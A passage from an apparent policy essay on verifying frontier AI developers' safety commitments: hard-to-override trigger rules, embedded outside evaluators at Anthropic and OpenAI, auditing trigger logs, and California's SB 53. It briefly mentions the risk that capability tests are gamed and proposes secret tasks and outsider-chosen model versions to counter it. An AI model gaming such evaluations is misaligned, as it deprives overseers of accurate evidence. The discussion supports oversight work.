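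This is a reason to make overrides difficult, though not impossible. The rule should be the default, and anyone who wants to depart from it should have to give written reasons and do so only for a limited time. The aducanumab case is a weaker argument against strict safety triggers than it appears. Stopping a trial early can lose the evidence that would have shown the mistake, whereas a developer that restricts a model unnecessarily can keep testing it and lift the restriction a month later. The risk of gaming is a reason to keep the test tasks secret and to let outsiders choose which version of the model is tested.

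### Verification from outside

Someone outside the company has to check that it followed its plan. One way is to embed evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he heads, committed to this unilaterally, and that a White House accord has since urged similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says that six METR staff have such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

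Redactions have already limited what readers can learn from METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration. They would be less of a problem for a registered trigger, because an auditor can recalculate the CUSUM in the specification from only the order of successes and failures, which reveals nothing about how to attack a computer. The auditor can also compare the log with the plan, look for missing batches and check that every override had a published reason. Confirming that the successes and failures are genuine takes more access, because the auditor has to regrade a random sample of attempts and plant some changes. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do both.

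Governments are also starting to check developers' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, examines how California should implement SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies power to verify what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report explains this approach as a response to the dilemma that lawmakers may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait.

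The report lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California still has to make. This choice may determine how useful verification is. If a company promises only to act on "meaningful uplift", an inspector can verify only that it considered the question. The inspector can check whether the company kept its promise if the framework specifies a detector, an alarm level, a deadline and a default. A law could require companies to fill in every row of a specification like the one above without prescribing the numbers, which would leave room for tests to improve.

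Amodei proposes federal legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Any such law would need more independent experts than the field now has. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, but since working on their report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.
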